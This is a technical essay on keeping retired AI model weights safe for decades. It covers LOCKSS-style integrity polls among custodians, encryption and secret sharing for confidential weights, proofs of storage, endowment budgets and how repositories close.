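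Each week, the lead archive should request a few randomly chosen blocks from each of the three other custodians with online copies and compare them with its records. Another custodian should check the lead archive in the same way. These checks would quickly reveal that a site had closed or lost its files, while full reads on the usual schedule would find smaller damage. The national library should check its tape less often, because mounting it takes staff time and could damage it. The advantage of the tape copy is that an intruder on the internet cannot reach it.

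Sending the package to a new site would take about 20 hours at 100 megabits per second, but finding a willing institution and agreeing on a contract could take a year. The custodians should therefore sign an agreement with a sixth institution in advance, which would probably shorten T more than a faster network would.

This plan suits V4 Pro because DeepSeek has published its weights. For secret weights, the custodians would need encrypted or split copies. If the budget covered only three copies of V4 Pro, the ones in Switzerland, Canada and Australia would be the best to keep, because they would still have separate administrators, funders and legal systems, and one would be offline.

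## Comparing copies among custodians who do not trust one another

The weekly checks in that plan rely on the lead archive's records. If a dishonest employee there altered both a file and its hash, the sound copies elsewhere would appear damaged, and staff might replace them. In a LOCKSS network, the libraries' boxes vote on which version is right, in what the designers called opinion polls, so no single custodian's records have that authority.

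### How a poll works

LOCKSS divides its holdings into archival units, typically one volume of a journal, and each poll covers one unit. In the version that CLOCKSS documents, a poll has five steps:

1. A box picks one of its archival units at random and becomes the poller. It invites a random sample of the other boxes to vote and sends them a freshly generated random number.
2. Each voter generates a random number of its own. For every file in its copy, it joins the two numbers to the file's contents and hashes the result. It sends the poller these hashes and its number.
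3. The poller repeats each voter's calculation on its own copy, using the same two numbers, and compares the results file by file.
4. If the voters' consensus differs from the poller's version of a file, or includes a file the poller lacks, the poller requests a copy from one of the voters in the consensus.
5. The poller checks that the new copy agrees with the consensus.

Without the random numbers, a box could hash a file once, delete it, and send the same hash in every later poll. This could also happen by accident if the software reused stored hashes after the disk had lost the file. Because the numbers are new each time, a voter cannot prepare its answer in advance and has to read the whole file again. The voter's number likewise forces the poller to reread its own copy. If the poller alone chose the number, it could reuse an old one and compare the votes with hashes from years earlier,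 when its own copy was still good.

A correct vote shows that the voter could read the file during the poll, but not that it has a separate copy. A university that had deleted DeepSeek V4 Pro could download it from Hugging Face when a poll began and still vote correctly. Two custodians who had quietly moved to the same storage provider and shared one copy could also both vote correctly. A deadline would help only a little, because hashing the model takes about half an hour and a ten-gigabit connection could download it in 12 minutes. So custodians still need to disclose where they keep their copies.

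### One poll with a damaged file

When the Center for Research Libraries audited CLOCKSS, its auditors asked to see polling and repair in action. Polls on real journals take a long time, and each box runs many at once, so the LOCKSS team set up five boxes with made-up files. In the first poll, all five copies agreed. For the second, the team damaged one text file on the first box, which then called a poll. The votes from the other four boxes did not match its copy of that file. The first box fetched the file from one of them, counted the votes again and found complete agreement.

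In a toy version, suppose the correct file is the number 417 and the damaged one is 418. The hash function adds the two random numbers to the file, squares the total and keeps the last three digits. The poller's random number is 52.

| Voter | Voter's number | Vote | Poller's result with the damaged file | Poller's result after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box 2 | 11 | 400 | 361 | 400 |
| Box 3 | 26 | 025 | 016 | 025 |
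| Box 4 | 38 | 049 | 064 | 049 |
| Box 5 | 73 | 764 | 849 | 764 |

Box 2, for example, calculates (52 + 11 + 417)² = 230,400 and sends the last three digits, 400. If the poller's number in the next poll is 90 and box 2 picks 11 again, the correct answer is 324, so the old vote is useless. Real hashes are much longer, and nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash.

The made-up files in these two polls were open to everyone, so any voter could send a repair. Most journals are restricted, and a voter sends a restricted file only if it has a record that the poller's copy once matched its own. The repair therefore replaces content the poller's library already had, and the network does not give journals to libraries that never subscribed. In a third test, written for this case, the boxes first agreed on sound copies. The team then damaged ten files on one box, and another box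 supplied the repairs because of the earlier agreement.

### Defences against a patient attacker

Accidental damage is usually different on every box, so the sound copies easily outvote a damaged one. Someone who wants to rewrite a published article has to plant the same false version on many boxes. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting in LOCKSS* (Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2003) describes a protocol designed to resist an attacker who takes over part of a network and then waits for years.

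Under their settings, a poller invites 20 boxes and needs at least ten votes. It keeps its copy if no more than three voters disagree, and replaces it if no more than three agree. Any result in between raises an alarm that library staff have to investigate. The attacker's boxes therefore vote honestly in almost every poll. They vote for the false version only when at most three honest boxes are voting, because they can then win without an alarm.

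Random sampling makes such polls rare. If all 20 invited boxes vote and the attacker controls a third of the boxes on the poller's list, the chance that three or fewer voters are honest is about one in 350,000. It rises to one in 780 if the attacker controls half the list, and to about one in nine at 70%.

The attacker's best preparation is therefore to fill the lists from which pollers choose voters. After each successful poll, a box removes ten voters from its list and adds boxes that other voters have nominated. A nominated box must first cast a correct vote that does not count. The attacker's boxes nominate only one another, so their share of the list tends to grow. To slow this growth, the designers added a step they call churning, in which each box also adds a few entries from a "friends list" of institutions that its operator knows.

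Each box calls polls on its own schedule, about every three months for each archival unit. An attacker can corrupt a box only through a poll that the box itself has called, so even unlimited computing power cannot speed up the attack.

A poller also has to supply the solution to a puzzle that takes much longer to solve than to check, and voters must do similar work. In the 2003 simulations, hashing the archival unit once took two minutes. A poll took 1,040 seconds of the poller's computing time for each voter, and 800 seconds of the voter's, so nobody could keep other boxes busy without doing a lot of computing themselves. The solving time depends on memory speed, which varies less between machines than processor speed.

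The alarms catch attacks because an attacker who wants to replace most copies has to pass through a stage when both versions are common. During that stage, the attacker's own boxes conceal the attack in some polls by voting for the true version. Honest boxes that have already received the false version still vote for it in those polls, and the split result alerts the staff.

### What the simulations found

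Maniatis and colleagues simulated 1,000 boxes, each holding the same archival unit. The attacker took over between 1% and 40% of them at the start, spent up to 20 years filling the lists, and then attacked for up to ten more years. The attacker had unlimited computing power and false identities, and knew the protocol's exact settings. The researchers considered the damage irrecoverable if more than half of all boxes belonged to the attacker or held the false version.

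When churning added friends equal to 10% of the list after each poll, an attacker with 34% of the boxes or fewer never caused irrecoverable damage. With 35% or more, the attacker succeeded in at most 12% of runs. At 34%, the attack raised a reader's chance of getting a bad copy by at most 2.7 percentage points beyond the effect of the takeover. Smaller attacks were slow. An attacker who started with 8% of the boxes needed more than 16 years to fill 40% of the lists, and another year to damage 0.8% of the copies.

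Churning made detection much more likely. With little of it, an attacker who started with 40% of the boxes was caught in time in as few as 37% of runs. Byzantine fault tolerance, an older family of methods for reaching agreement among unreliable machines, gives firmer guarantees, but only if no more than a third of the machines are faulty or hostile. The LOCKSS designers thought nobody could guarantee that limit on the internet, and preferred a system whose protection weakens gradually.

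Staff will ignore alarms that are usually false. In runs without an attacker, even when each box suffered hidden damage once every five years, it raised a false alarm only about once in 120 years. In the real test network, such damage had affected polls on only one box in more than 200 machine-years.

In the 2003 design, an attacker with about 60 machines could send so many requests that none of the 1,000 boxes could complete a poll. Boxes raised an alarm after nine months without a result, but damage could build up in the meantime. Giuli, Maniatis and colleagues (2005), in *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System*, changed the protocol to prevent this. A poller now collects votes one at a time over about three months, so it no longer needs ten voters to be free at once. Each box also records whether another box has supplied as many votes as it has requested. It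 rejects most invitations from unknown boxes and from those that have supplied too few votes, and considers at most one such invitation a day for each archival unit.

They tested the new version on 100 honest boxes over two simulated years. Each box held up to 600 archival units of half a gigabyte. The attacker again had unlimited computing power, but controlled no boxes in the network. The next table gives the average share of damaged copies when each box held 600 units and the attacker targeted all of them.

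| Attack | Damaged copies per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 5.2 |
| Worthless invitations for two years | 5.9 |
| Continuous invitations with genuine puzzle solutions | 6.2 to 6.4 |
| All communication between boxes blocked for 180 days at a time, with 30-day breaks | 35 |

Even the worst of these attacks, which would require cutting off 100 libraries for six months at a time, left more than 99.6% of copies intact. Attackers who solved the puzzles and followed the protocol to the end made each poll take about two and a half times as much work for the honest boxes. The boxes' average load rose from 9% to 21%, which an ordinary computer could handle.

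Both models leave out important risks. The 2003 paper assumes that libraries run several independently written versions of the software, but Stanford wrote nearly all of it. None of these simulations covers a flaw that exposes every box at once. The 2003 model also assumes that a captured box stays captured and that the attacker never captures any more. Its designers had not shown that their attacker was using the best possible strategy. In the 2005 model, every box holds every archival unit, and the researchers ran each test only three times, though they deliberately exaggerated the rate of accidental damage. The simulations are good evidence that sampling, slow polls and alarms work well together, but they cannot be used to estimate a particular network's chance of surviving an attack.

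### CLOCKSS and the current software

Every connection between the 12 CLOCKSS boxes requires a security certificate at both ends. Outsiders therefore cannot add false boxes, so CLOCKSS leaves out the defences against them. The certificates make CLOCKSS dependent on long-lived secrets, which the original designers had wanted to avoid.

According to its documentation, written around 2014, each box calls a poll on each archival unit about every 100 days. With 12 boxes, one of the copies of a given volume is checked about every eight days. In 59 days of monitoring the network, the LOCKSS team recorded more than 40,000 completed polls. The great majority showed complete agreement. Most of the others probably involved boxes that were still collecting the content.

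CLOCKSS's *Archive Nodes* still lists 12 boxes at 11 institutions, since Stanford has two. Six are in the United States, and the others in Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The 100-day interval may have changed as the archive has grown. The results for 1,000 independent boxes don't transfer to this network, because a third of CLOCKSS is only four boxes, and all 12 run the same software under central management. Its polls are well suited to finding accidental damage, or tampering at a few sites, but would be much less useful against an attacker who controlled the whole network's software.

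*Enhancing the LOCKSS Digital Preservation Technology* (Rosenthal, Vargas and colleagues, 2015) describes several improvements, including two-way polls. In the older polls, only the poller found out whether two copies matched. A voter can now send a second random number and get a hash back from the poller, so one exchange tests the match in both directions. This gives each box more partners that will send it repairs. In CLOCKSS, the typical time for a copy to gain another partner fell from 30–60 days to 10–20 days.

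Boxes can now also compare their files with stored hashes between polls. LOCKSS does not treat a stored hash as proof, but a mismatch moves the archival unit up the queue for a full poll and a match moves it down, which saves work. This change and a less demanding kind of poll that samples the files made little difference to CLOCKSS. They helped more in the global LOCKSS network, where nearly 150 libraries held different collections.

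LOCKSS 2.x is a thorough rewrite that keeps the same polling protocol. The old single program is now a set of components in containers, and libraries can leave out those they don't need. It stores content in WARC files, a standard format for web archives, and keeps its records in a database. It can also spread one archival unit over several storage areas, which would be useful for a large model. Boxes running the old and new versions can work in the same network, so libraries can upgrade one at a time.

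### Polling on model weights

Polls would be practical even for a very large model. Suppose five institutions each held Kimi K3 and each called a poll every three months. Every site would read its whole copy 20 times a year, 16 times for the others' polls and four times for its own, because a poller can calculate the hashes for all the voters in a single reading. At 52 minutes per reading, that is about 17 hours a year. The puzzles would add hours of computing to each poll, but institutions that know one another and use certificates can omit them.

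LOCKSS would need some testing with files as large as model weights. According to LOCKSS, its largest network, CLOCKSS, holds over 100 terabytes, including some files of several gigabytes. The weight files of V4 Pro and Kimi K3 are mostly 14 to 17 gigabytes. The CLOCKSS procedure replaces a whole file when it finds damage, while the 2005 protocol replaces only the damaged block. Either would work for weights, since sending a whole V4 Pro file takes about 19 minutes at 100 megabits per second.

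Having few holders is a bigger problem. If there are only two copies and they disagree, there is no majority to identify the wrong one, so at least three are needed. LOCKSS recommends a minimum of four because one is likely to be unavailable at any given time. The five-copy plan for V4 Pro would only just meet this minimum because the offline tape in Australia could not take part in regular polls.

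With only four boxes online, each box always polls the same three voters, so random sampling gives no protection. Landslides also become hard to define. Giuli and colleagues give 80% as an example of the majority a poller might require. If one of the four copies is damaged, the box holding it will lose its own poll by three votes to none and get a repair. When a box with a sound copy calls a poll, however, only two of its three voters will agree with it. That is 67%, which falls short of 80%, so the box will raise an alarm. Such alarms would be a nuisance in a network of 1,000 boxes, but four institutions can tolerate them because damage should be rare and their staff can telephone one another.

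If two of the four custodians hold the same altered version, the vote is tied. Publishers did not sign their articles when the LOCKSS team designed the protocol, so agreement among libraries was the best evidence available. An AI company, however, can sign the hashes of its weights before depositing them, so one copy that matches those hashes is better evidence than three that do not. Custodians would need a majority vote only if they had lost the original hashes or no longer trusted the signature.

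The fresh random numbers are therefore the most useful part of the protocol for weights. They let any custodian test whether another can still read every file, and the reply is only a few dozen bytes per file. In the five-copy plan, the lead archive requests actual blocks of the model each week. Requesting hashes instead would test the same thing without sending any of the weights, which is an advantage if the weights are secret. Any custodian could run the test, so nobody would have to trust the lead archive.

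These comparisons require the copies to be identical, byte for byte. Journal websites often insert the subscribing library's name or the download date into a page, so LOCKSS removes such details before it compares copies. Weights have no such details, but converting a model to a new format changes its hashes, so custodians should run polls on the original files and treat each conversion as a separate archival unit. They should also copy one container image to every site, because images built separately may differ in small ways, such as dates. Copies encrypted with different keys would not match either.

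The rule about restricted journals would suit secret weights, because nobody could use a repair request to get a first copy. But the past agreement it requires should cover every file. Rosenthal and colleagues let boxes establish agreement through the sampled polls, which include each file with a set probability. If a poll included each of V4 Pro's 64 weight files with a probability of one in 16, a member with only half the files would have about a 13% chance that none of the missing ones came up. It could then request the other half as a repair. A company with secret weights should not accept that risk, even if a journal publisher might.

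Even a full match shows only that an institution had the weights in the past. Its contract may have ended since then, or an intruder may have taken over its box and deleted the files to request new ones. The rule also prevents a new custodian from getting its first copy through a poll, so when a member closes, the others would have to send the files to its replacement some other way. For secret weights, staff at the institution supplying a repair should confirm by telephone that the request is genuine and that the requesting custodian is still entitled to the files.

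## Keeping copies of something that must stay secret

Every institution that holds a copy for repairing damaged copies elsewhere is also a place from which someone could steal the weights. This hardly matters for an open-weight model, so its custodians can treat each extra copy as a gain. With secret weights, an extra copy makes loss less likely but theft more likely. Theft is also harder to put right than the loss of a single copy, which a custodian can replace from another. The custodian cannot recall stolen weights, and may never learn of the theft because the original is still there.

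### How archives guard confidential material

Archives mostly protect confidential data by controlling who can access the files. The Digital Preservation Coalition advises against encrypting archival copies where possible, because encryption complicates preservation and a lost key makes the files unreadable. Its handbook suggests locked-down terminals in secure rooms, or strong identity checks for remote users, but warns that these may not always be enough.

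Users of the most sensitive data never receive a copy. The UK Data Service's Secure Lab lets approved researchers work with records that might identify people, but they cannot download them. The Justice Data Lab works with organisations that try to reduce reoffending. It compares their participants with a matched group and gives them the results, but not access to the records.

Portable media are harder to guard. NDSA's *Preservation Storage Topic 1*, a 2012 discussion among archivists, describes a repository that was preparing to archive e-mail. It had decided that firewalls, a private network and regular break-in tests made encryption unnecessary on its disks, but it would have had to encrypt its tapes, so it considered giving up tape. Another participant supplied clients with unencrypted tapes because staff turnover could leave nobody who knew where the keys were. An entire model fits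 on one disk that an employee could carry out of the building, so access controls alone are weak protection for valuable weights.

### Encrypted copies and their keys

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. A custodian can then spread encrypted copies widely, but has to keep the key, typically 32 bytes long, safe and secret for as long as it keeps the file. If the key is lost, every copy becomes unreadable.

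The LOCKSS designers tried to avoid relying on long-lived keys. Maniatis and colleagues argued that the usual preservation methods do not work for keys, because it is effectively impossible to replicate, audit, repair or regenerate them safely. Keys also tend to leak over time, and recovering from a leak is extremely difficult. In their design, a box therefore needs to keep a secret only for the few hours of a poll. That works for journals because the libraries in the network are allowed to read them. With secret weights, anyone holding an unencrypted, complete copy could read them, so the custodian needs either a long-lived key or some way of dividing the weights.

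Even experts lose keys, as happened in 2025 at the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main academic body for cryptography. Three trustees each held part of the key to its election results, all three parts were needed, and one trustee lost his. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" in a notice reposted in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025). *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association decided to repeat the election with a key that any two of the three trustees could use. An election can be repeated, but retraining a lost model is not certain to produce the same one.

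In the NDSA discussion, Micah Altman pointed to less obvious ways that encryption can destroy files, including faulty software that corrupts them unnoticed, proprietary methods that nobody can later reproduce, and devices that erase their own keys by mistake. A custodian should therefore use a published encryption method, store the decryption program with the files, and decrypt each new copy once to check it against the developer's hashes.

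### Why custodians must plan to re-encrypt

Ciphers also become easier to break over time. *POTSHARDS* (Storer, Greenan and colleagues, 2007) notes that DES, a former US standard, seemed secure in 1976, but by 1999 a DES message could be cracked in under a day. AI can now help find new attacks. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) describes two that the company's researchers found this way. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other improves on earlier attacks against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for stored data. Neither attack affected systems in use at the time.

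In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) reported on 5 December that each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which rest on different mathematics. Both companies had planned to switch their own systems to those standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027. In the *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), released on 2 December, Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and others urged everyone to switch as soon as possible.

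A custodian can't tell from the statement whether its copies are at risk. The flaws are in the mathematics and have always existed, so if a custodian used an affected method, its oldest files are as exposed as its newest. The custodian needs a register of the methods that protect each copy, key and transfer between sites, someone with the authority to order a change, and a procedure that staff have rehearsed.

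Large archives may be unable to re-encrypt their data in time. Smith, Tabassum and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Secure Archival is Hard... Really Hard* that reading everything would alone take 6.75 months at the Oak Ridge laboratory's archive, 8.3 months at one of CERN's and more than ten months at the European weather centre's. They expected writing the new files to at least double these times, and the archives' normal work to double them again. By contrast, staff could re-encrypt and check an online copy of a single model, Kimi K3, in an afternoon.

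Re-encryption does not protect copies that thieves already have. An attacker can steal an encrypted file now and wait for someone to break the cipher, which security specialists call "harvest now, decrypt later". *On the Practical Feasibility of Harvest-Now, Decrypt-Later Attacks* (2026) uses storage prices of $12.16 to $14.74 per terabyte per year. At those prices, keeping a stolen copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $20 a year.

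As a precaution, a custodian can encrypt the file several times with different ciphers. If the design is sound, a thief must break all of them, so the file is at least as safe as it would be with the strongest cipher alone. But the custodian must then preserve several keys, and losing any of them makes the file unreadable.

### Splitting a secret into pieces

Secret sharing protects a file without relying on a cipher. The owner divides the file into n pieces so that any k of them restore it, but k − 1 reveal nothing. Shamir published a simple way to do this in *How to Share a Secret* (1979).

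Suppose the secret is the number 5 and any three of five holders should be able to recover it. The owner picks two random numbers, say 3 and 2, and forms the curve q(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x². Each holder receives one of its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 19, 32, 49 and 70. Only one curve of this kind passes through any three of these points, so any three holders can work out the curve and its value at x = 0, which is the secret. The first three holders would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5.

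A thief with only the first two pieces can work out that the secret equals the third piece minus 27, but the third piece could be anything, so the secret could be too. To make every secret equally likely, real systems divide each result by a prime number and keep the remainder. Dividing by 101 would leave the five pieces above unchanged. To share a large file, a computer treats it as a long series of numbers and shares each one using new random choices. Because two pieces contain no information about the secret, no future computer or mathematical discovery can extract it from them.

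This protection takes a lot of space because each piece is as large as the original file. Smith and colleagues note that perfect secrecy makes this unavoidable. The space required is a serious objection for an archive of many petabytes, but five pieces of Kimi K3 would take up 7.8 terabytes, the same as five ordinary copies. The greater drawback is lower durability, since a model kept as five full copies survives the loss of any four, while a three-of-five split survives the loss of only two pieces.

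Shamir intended his scheme mainly for keys. Custodians can encrypt the weights, give a full encrypted copy to each of five holders, and split only the key, so the pieces are tiny. Any three holders can replace a lost piece, which answers part of the LOCKSS designers' objection. However, the weights are again only as safe as the cipher.

### The odds of loss and exposure

Suppose that over some period each holder keeps its copy or piece with probability 0.9 and leaks it with probability 0.05. With a three-of-five split, at least three pieces must survive:

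10 × 0.9³ × 0.1² + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 0.9⁵ = 0.991

The same formula with 0.05 and 0.95 gives a 0.0012 chance that at least three leak. With three plain copies, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.1³ = 0.999, and the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.95³ = 0.143.

| Arrangement | Chance of recovery | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One plain copy | 90% | 5% |
| Three plain copies | 99.9% | 14.3% |
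| Five plain copies | 99.999% | 22.6% |
| Weights split, all three of three needed | 72.9% | 0.01% |
| Weights split, any two of three needed | 97.2% | 0.7% |
| Weights split, any three of five needed | 99.1% | 0.12% |
| Weights split, any four of seven needed | 99.7% | 0.02% |
| Five encrypted copies, key split three of five | 99.1% | 0.12%, or 22.6% if the cipher fails |

The last row assumes that a holder who leaks exposes both its encrypted copy and its piece of the key. Compared with three plain copies, the three-of-five split makes exposure about 120 times less likely and loss nearly nine times more likely. That is a good trade for weights that could do serious harm if leaked, but a poor one for a model whose maker will publish it next year.

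These figures assume that holders fail and leak independently. If a single flaw, such as a bug in software they all run, had a 1% chance of exposing every piece, the three-of-five split's risk of exposure would rise from 0.12% to about 1.1%. The risk for three plain copies would rise only from 14.3% to 15.1%. Choosing holders with different software, staff and legal systems therefore matters more for the split than for plain copies. No country should have three of the five holders, because a court there could order them to reassemble the model.

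Thieves can also collect pieces slowly. If the period in the example is ten years and nobody changes the pieces, the chance that three have leaked after fifty years is about 8%. Shamir suggested drawing a new random curve with the same secret from time to time, because old pieces do not combine with new ones. Doing this every decade would cut the fifty-year risk to about 0.6%. *Evaluating DV/CV-QKD Architectures for SAFE Long-Term Secure Storage* (2026) adds the condition that holders securely delete their old pieces. To replace the pieces, every holder usually sends data to every other. For Kimi K3, each would upload about 6.2 terabytes, taking nearly six days at 100 megabits per second. Couriers with disks might be safer, since the encryption that protects internet transfers can fail too.

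The threshold also determines who can revive a model, regardless of the contract's release terms. In a three-of-five split, any three holders could rebuild it without the board's approval, and any three could block a revival by refusing to take part. A dishonest holder might supply a false piece. The custodians could detect the bad result by checking it against the developer's signed hashes, then try other sets of three until one matched.

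### The POTSHARDS design

POTSHARDS, a research archive from the University of California, Santa Cruz, applied secret sharing to whole files. Storer and colleagues wanted future readers to be able to recover a file even if its owner had died and no key or catalogue remained. Their system stores a file in three steps:

1. It splits the file into two fragments, both of which are needed. One is random data, and the other is the file combined with that data.
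2. It splits each fragment into three "shards", any two of which restore the fragment.
3. It sends the shards to independent archives, so that no archive has enough to rebuild anything.

Splitting the file twice lets the designers adjust secrecy and durability separately. The resulting pieces take up six times the space of the original, and further redundancy between the archives adds more.

Owners normally keep an index of their shards. Each shard also contains an "approximate pointer" to a range of possible names for the next one, so an owner who loses the index can collect all of their shards and try the combinations. A thief with one shard would have to request many others, including some that do not exist, and the archives would probably notice.

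When an archive fails, the others can rebuild its shards without showing one another their data. Each archive disguises its contribution with random numbers before adding it to a running total, and sends the random numbers only to the replacement archive, which removes them from the final total. Custodians of split weights need a similar method, because collecting three pieces in one place to repair a fourth would briefly expose the whole model.

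The prototype survived the loss of an entire archive, but it read and wrote only 2.5 to 5 megabytes per second. Reading or writing Kimi K3's weights at that speed would take four to seven days, which is tolerable for a file that people rarely open.

### Testing possession without reading the file

A custodian of secret weights also needs to know that the other holders still have their copies. An outside auditor should not have its own copy, but it can use a proof of retrievability to check that a holder still has the weights.

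Juels and Kaliski's *PORs* begins with a simple method. Before depositing the file, the owner hashes it with each of a series of secret random keys and stores the results. For each test, the auditor reveals one unused key and asks the holder for the hash. As in a LOCKSS poll, the holder has to read the whole file to answer, but here the auditor needs no copy and learns nothing useful about the contents.

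Their main scheme avoids reading the whole file in each test. The owner adds error-correcting data, encrypts the file, and then hides small random blocks, called sentinels, throughout it. The holder can't distinguish the sentinels from the encrypted data. In each test, the auditor asks for the blocks at certain positions and checks them against the expected values. A holder that has lost much of the file will have lost some sentinels too, and the error-correcting data can repair damage too small for the test to detect.

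In the paper's example, a two-gigabyte file grows by about 15% and contains a million sentinels. Each test uses up 1,000 of them, so the file can be tested daily for almost three years. If the holder has corrupted 0.5% of the blocks, one test has at least a 71.3% chance of detecting it, and the chance that twelve tests all miss it is less than one in a million. A century of daily tests would need about 0.6 gigabytes of sentinels, which is negligible compared with the size of Kimi K3.

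For a few models, the simpler method is probably better. A monthly test would take the holder less than an hour and detect even one changed bit, and the auditor could store 100 years of test keys and answers in under 100 kilobytes. The sentinel method suits larger collections. With either method, the owner should give the auditor only the test questions and answers, never the key that decrypts the weights.

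Encrypting each holder's copy with a different key would also stop two holders from secretly sharing one copy, since neither could use the other's file to answer its own tests. But a holder could still pass the tests and then refuse to release the file, as Juels and Kaliski acknowledge.

### What has run at scale

Ordinary encryption is by far the most common of these methods. According to Smith and colleagues, Amazon, Google and Microsoft all use AES for stored data. The only other method they found in commercial archives was AONT-RS, used by Cleversafe, a storage company that IBM later acquired. AONT-RS encrypts a file, hides the key within the encrypted data and spreads the result over several sites. Nobody has to look after a separate key, and it takes much less space than secret sharing. But if the cipher or hash function fails, a thief who has even one piece can read its contents.

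Filecoin, a network where customers pay independent data centres to store files, uses proofs of storage commercially. The data centres submit cryptographic proofs every day and lose a deposit if they repeatedly fail. In its review of 2025, five years after its launch, Filecoin described itself as the largest decentralised storage network. Its proofs differ from the sentinel scheme, but they show that routine automated testing is practical.

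Secret sharing of whole files has stayed mostly in research, largely because it needs so much space and network traffic. Custodians could manage both for a handful of models, but they would be relying on software with little practical testing. If the weights are secret mainly for commercial reasons, encrypted copies with a split key are probably good enough, because newer models will usually be better than a stolen one by the time anyone breaks the cipher. The case for splitting the weights themselves is stronger if the model might have interests, since a thief who decrypted it in fifty years could still run it in ways that violated those interests.

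## Paying for custody and planning for the custodian's end

Keeping a model for fifty years, whole or in pieces, means paying for storage and staff every year. The company that made the model may stop paying long before the fifty years are up, and the archive holding it may close.

### How large an endowment has to be

Most archives depend on yearly fees or grants. An endowment is a sum paid at the start and invested, so that the returns and capital cover all later costs. Rosenthal explains on DSHR's Blog (2019) why research data often needs one. When a grant ends or a professor dies, nobody is left to pay annually, so the repository has to charge for everything up front. The same problem arises with a retired model whose maker has gone bankrupt.

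Suppose custody costs C in the first year, payable at the start of each year. The cost falls by a fraction g a year, and the fund earns a real return r, meaning a return after inflation. The payment due after t years is C(1 − g)ᵗ, and the custodian needs C(1 − g)ᵗ/(1 + r)ᵗ today to cover it. Each of these amounts is (1 − g)/(1 + r) times the one before, so the total for all future years is

C × (1 + r)/(r + g)

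The next table gives the result for a real return of 2%.

| Change in yearly cost | Endowment, as a multiple of C |
|---|---|
| Falls 30% a year | 3.2 |
| Falls 20% a year | 4.6 |
| Falls 10% a year | 8.5 |
| Falls 5% a year | 14.6 |
| Does not change | 51 |
| Rises 1% a year | 102 |
| Rises 2% a year or more | No sum is enough |

Small errors in g matter little when costs are falling fast, but they matter a great deal when costs are barely falling. *Toward an Economic Model of Long-Term Storage* found a similar pattern by simulation. It modelled an archive that replaced its disks every seven years and calculated the endowment that would have a 98% chance of lasting a century. The formula assumes a steady return, so a real fund needs a margin in case its investments do badly in the early years.

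An early scheme at Princeton relied on storage costs falling fast. DSHR's Blog (2014) recounts that Serge Goldstein calculated in 2010 that the university could store data forever if it charged double the initial cost. This works if each replacement costs half as much as the last, because 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on add up to 2. Princeton charged $3,000 per terabyte when a shop sold disks for $50 per terabyte. Rosenthal concluded that Princeton either was paying far too much for disks or, like him, did not trust the calculation.

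*The Economics of Long-Term Digital Storage* (Rosenthal et al., 2012) examines what would happen if the thirty-year fall in storage costs slowed or stopped. That fall has reversed for now. Huxiu's *被看衰的HDD，凭什么成了AI 的“数据终点站”？* (2026) reports that the average price of hard disk storage per gigabyte was 14% higher in the second quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Demand from AI data centres caused the rise, and the article forecasts no large increase in supply before 2028. Tom's Hardware's *Enterprise SSDs cost 18.6 times more than HDDs* reports that hard disks are sold out through 2027.

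Small archives may be paying more than these averages suggest. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) found that hard disks and solid-state drives had both doubled in price. *AI 加持、通用型缺貨 HDD 價格連 5 季上漲、漲幅擴大* (TechNews, 2026) reports that manufacturers are supplying data centres first, which leaves ordinary disks scarce.

A temporary rise in the yearly cost is affordable. If the cost grew by 14% for two years and then fell by 10% a year, the endowment would have to be 12.7 times C instead of 8.5 times. If prices permanently stopped falling, it would have to be 51 times C.

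### A budget for one model

Five copies of DeepSeek V4 Pro take up about 4.5 terabytes. For illustration, suppose that storage a custodian can read every month costs $100 per terabyte per year, including the checks, which is several times the price of the cheapest archival storage. Suppose also that each of the five institutions spends two working days a year on the model, at $75 an hour, and that renting a suitable chip costs $5 an hour. V4 Pro needs about eight of these chips.

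| Purpose | First year | Endowment |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and checks, if costs fall 10% a year | $450 | $3,800 |
| Storage and checks, if costs do not fall | $450 | $23,000 |
| Staff, if wages only keep up with inflation | $6,000 | $306,000 |
| Running the model for one day a year, if costs fall 10% a year | $960 | $8,200 |
| Running the model all the time, if costs fall 10% a year | $350,000 | $3 million |

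Staff are the main expense for a single model, and the price of disks hardly matters. Staff work does not get cheaper as technology improves. If wages rose 1% a year faster than inflation, the staff endowment would double to $612,000. Preparing and testing the package at the start would cost extra, and other archives have often spent more on intake than on storage.

Much of the staff work is the same for one model as for many. If a hundred models took ten times as much work as one, the staff endowment would be about $31,000 per model. It therefore makes sense for several AI companies to share a custodian.

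The budget for running models should be separate from the budget for preserving them. Running a model continuously for a year would cost more than the entire staff endowment, so a board that revived one model could use up the money meant for all the others. A company could reasonably pay for storage now and leave open whether anyone will ever owe the model more, but it should not describe the storage payment as covering a revival.

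### How repositories close

An endowment does not help much if the institution that hosts the archive loses interest in it. Strecker, Pampel and colleagues (2023), in *Disappearing repositories*, found that 191 of the 3,069 research data repositories in a registry, or 6.2%, had closed. The median age at closure was 12 years among the 158 whose dates they could establish. Repositories probably last longer than that on average, because this figure excludes those still open.

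Strecker and her co-authors could find no reason for 120 of the closures. Among the other 71, a reorganisation or a completed mission was a factor in 37 and a loss of funding in 27. Technical trouble and hacking were much rarer. Eighty-four repositories, or 44%, had moved their data to another repository, and 23 still offered limited access, for instance through a bare file server. Ninety had done neither, so their data may be lost.

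In three cases the successor also closed, and in one of these the researchers could not find where the data went next. A custodian should therefore ask about its successor's own succession plan.

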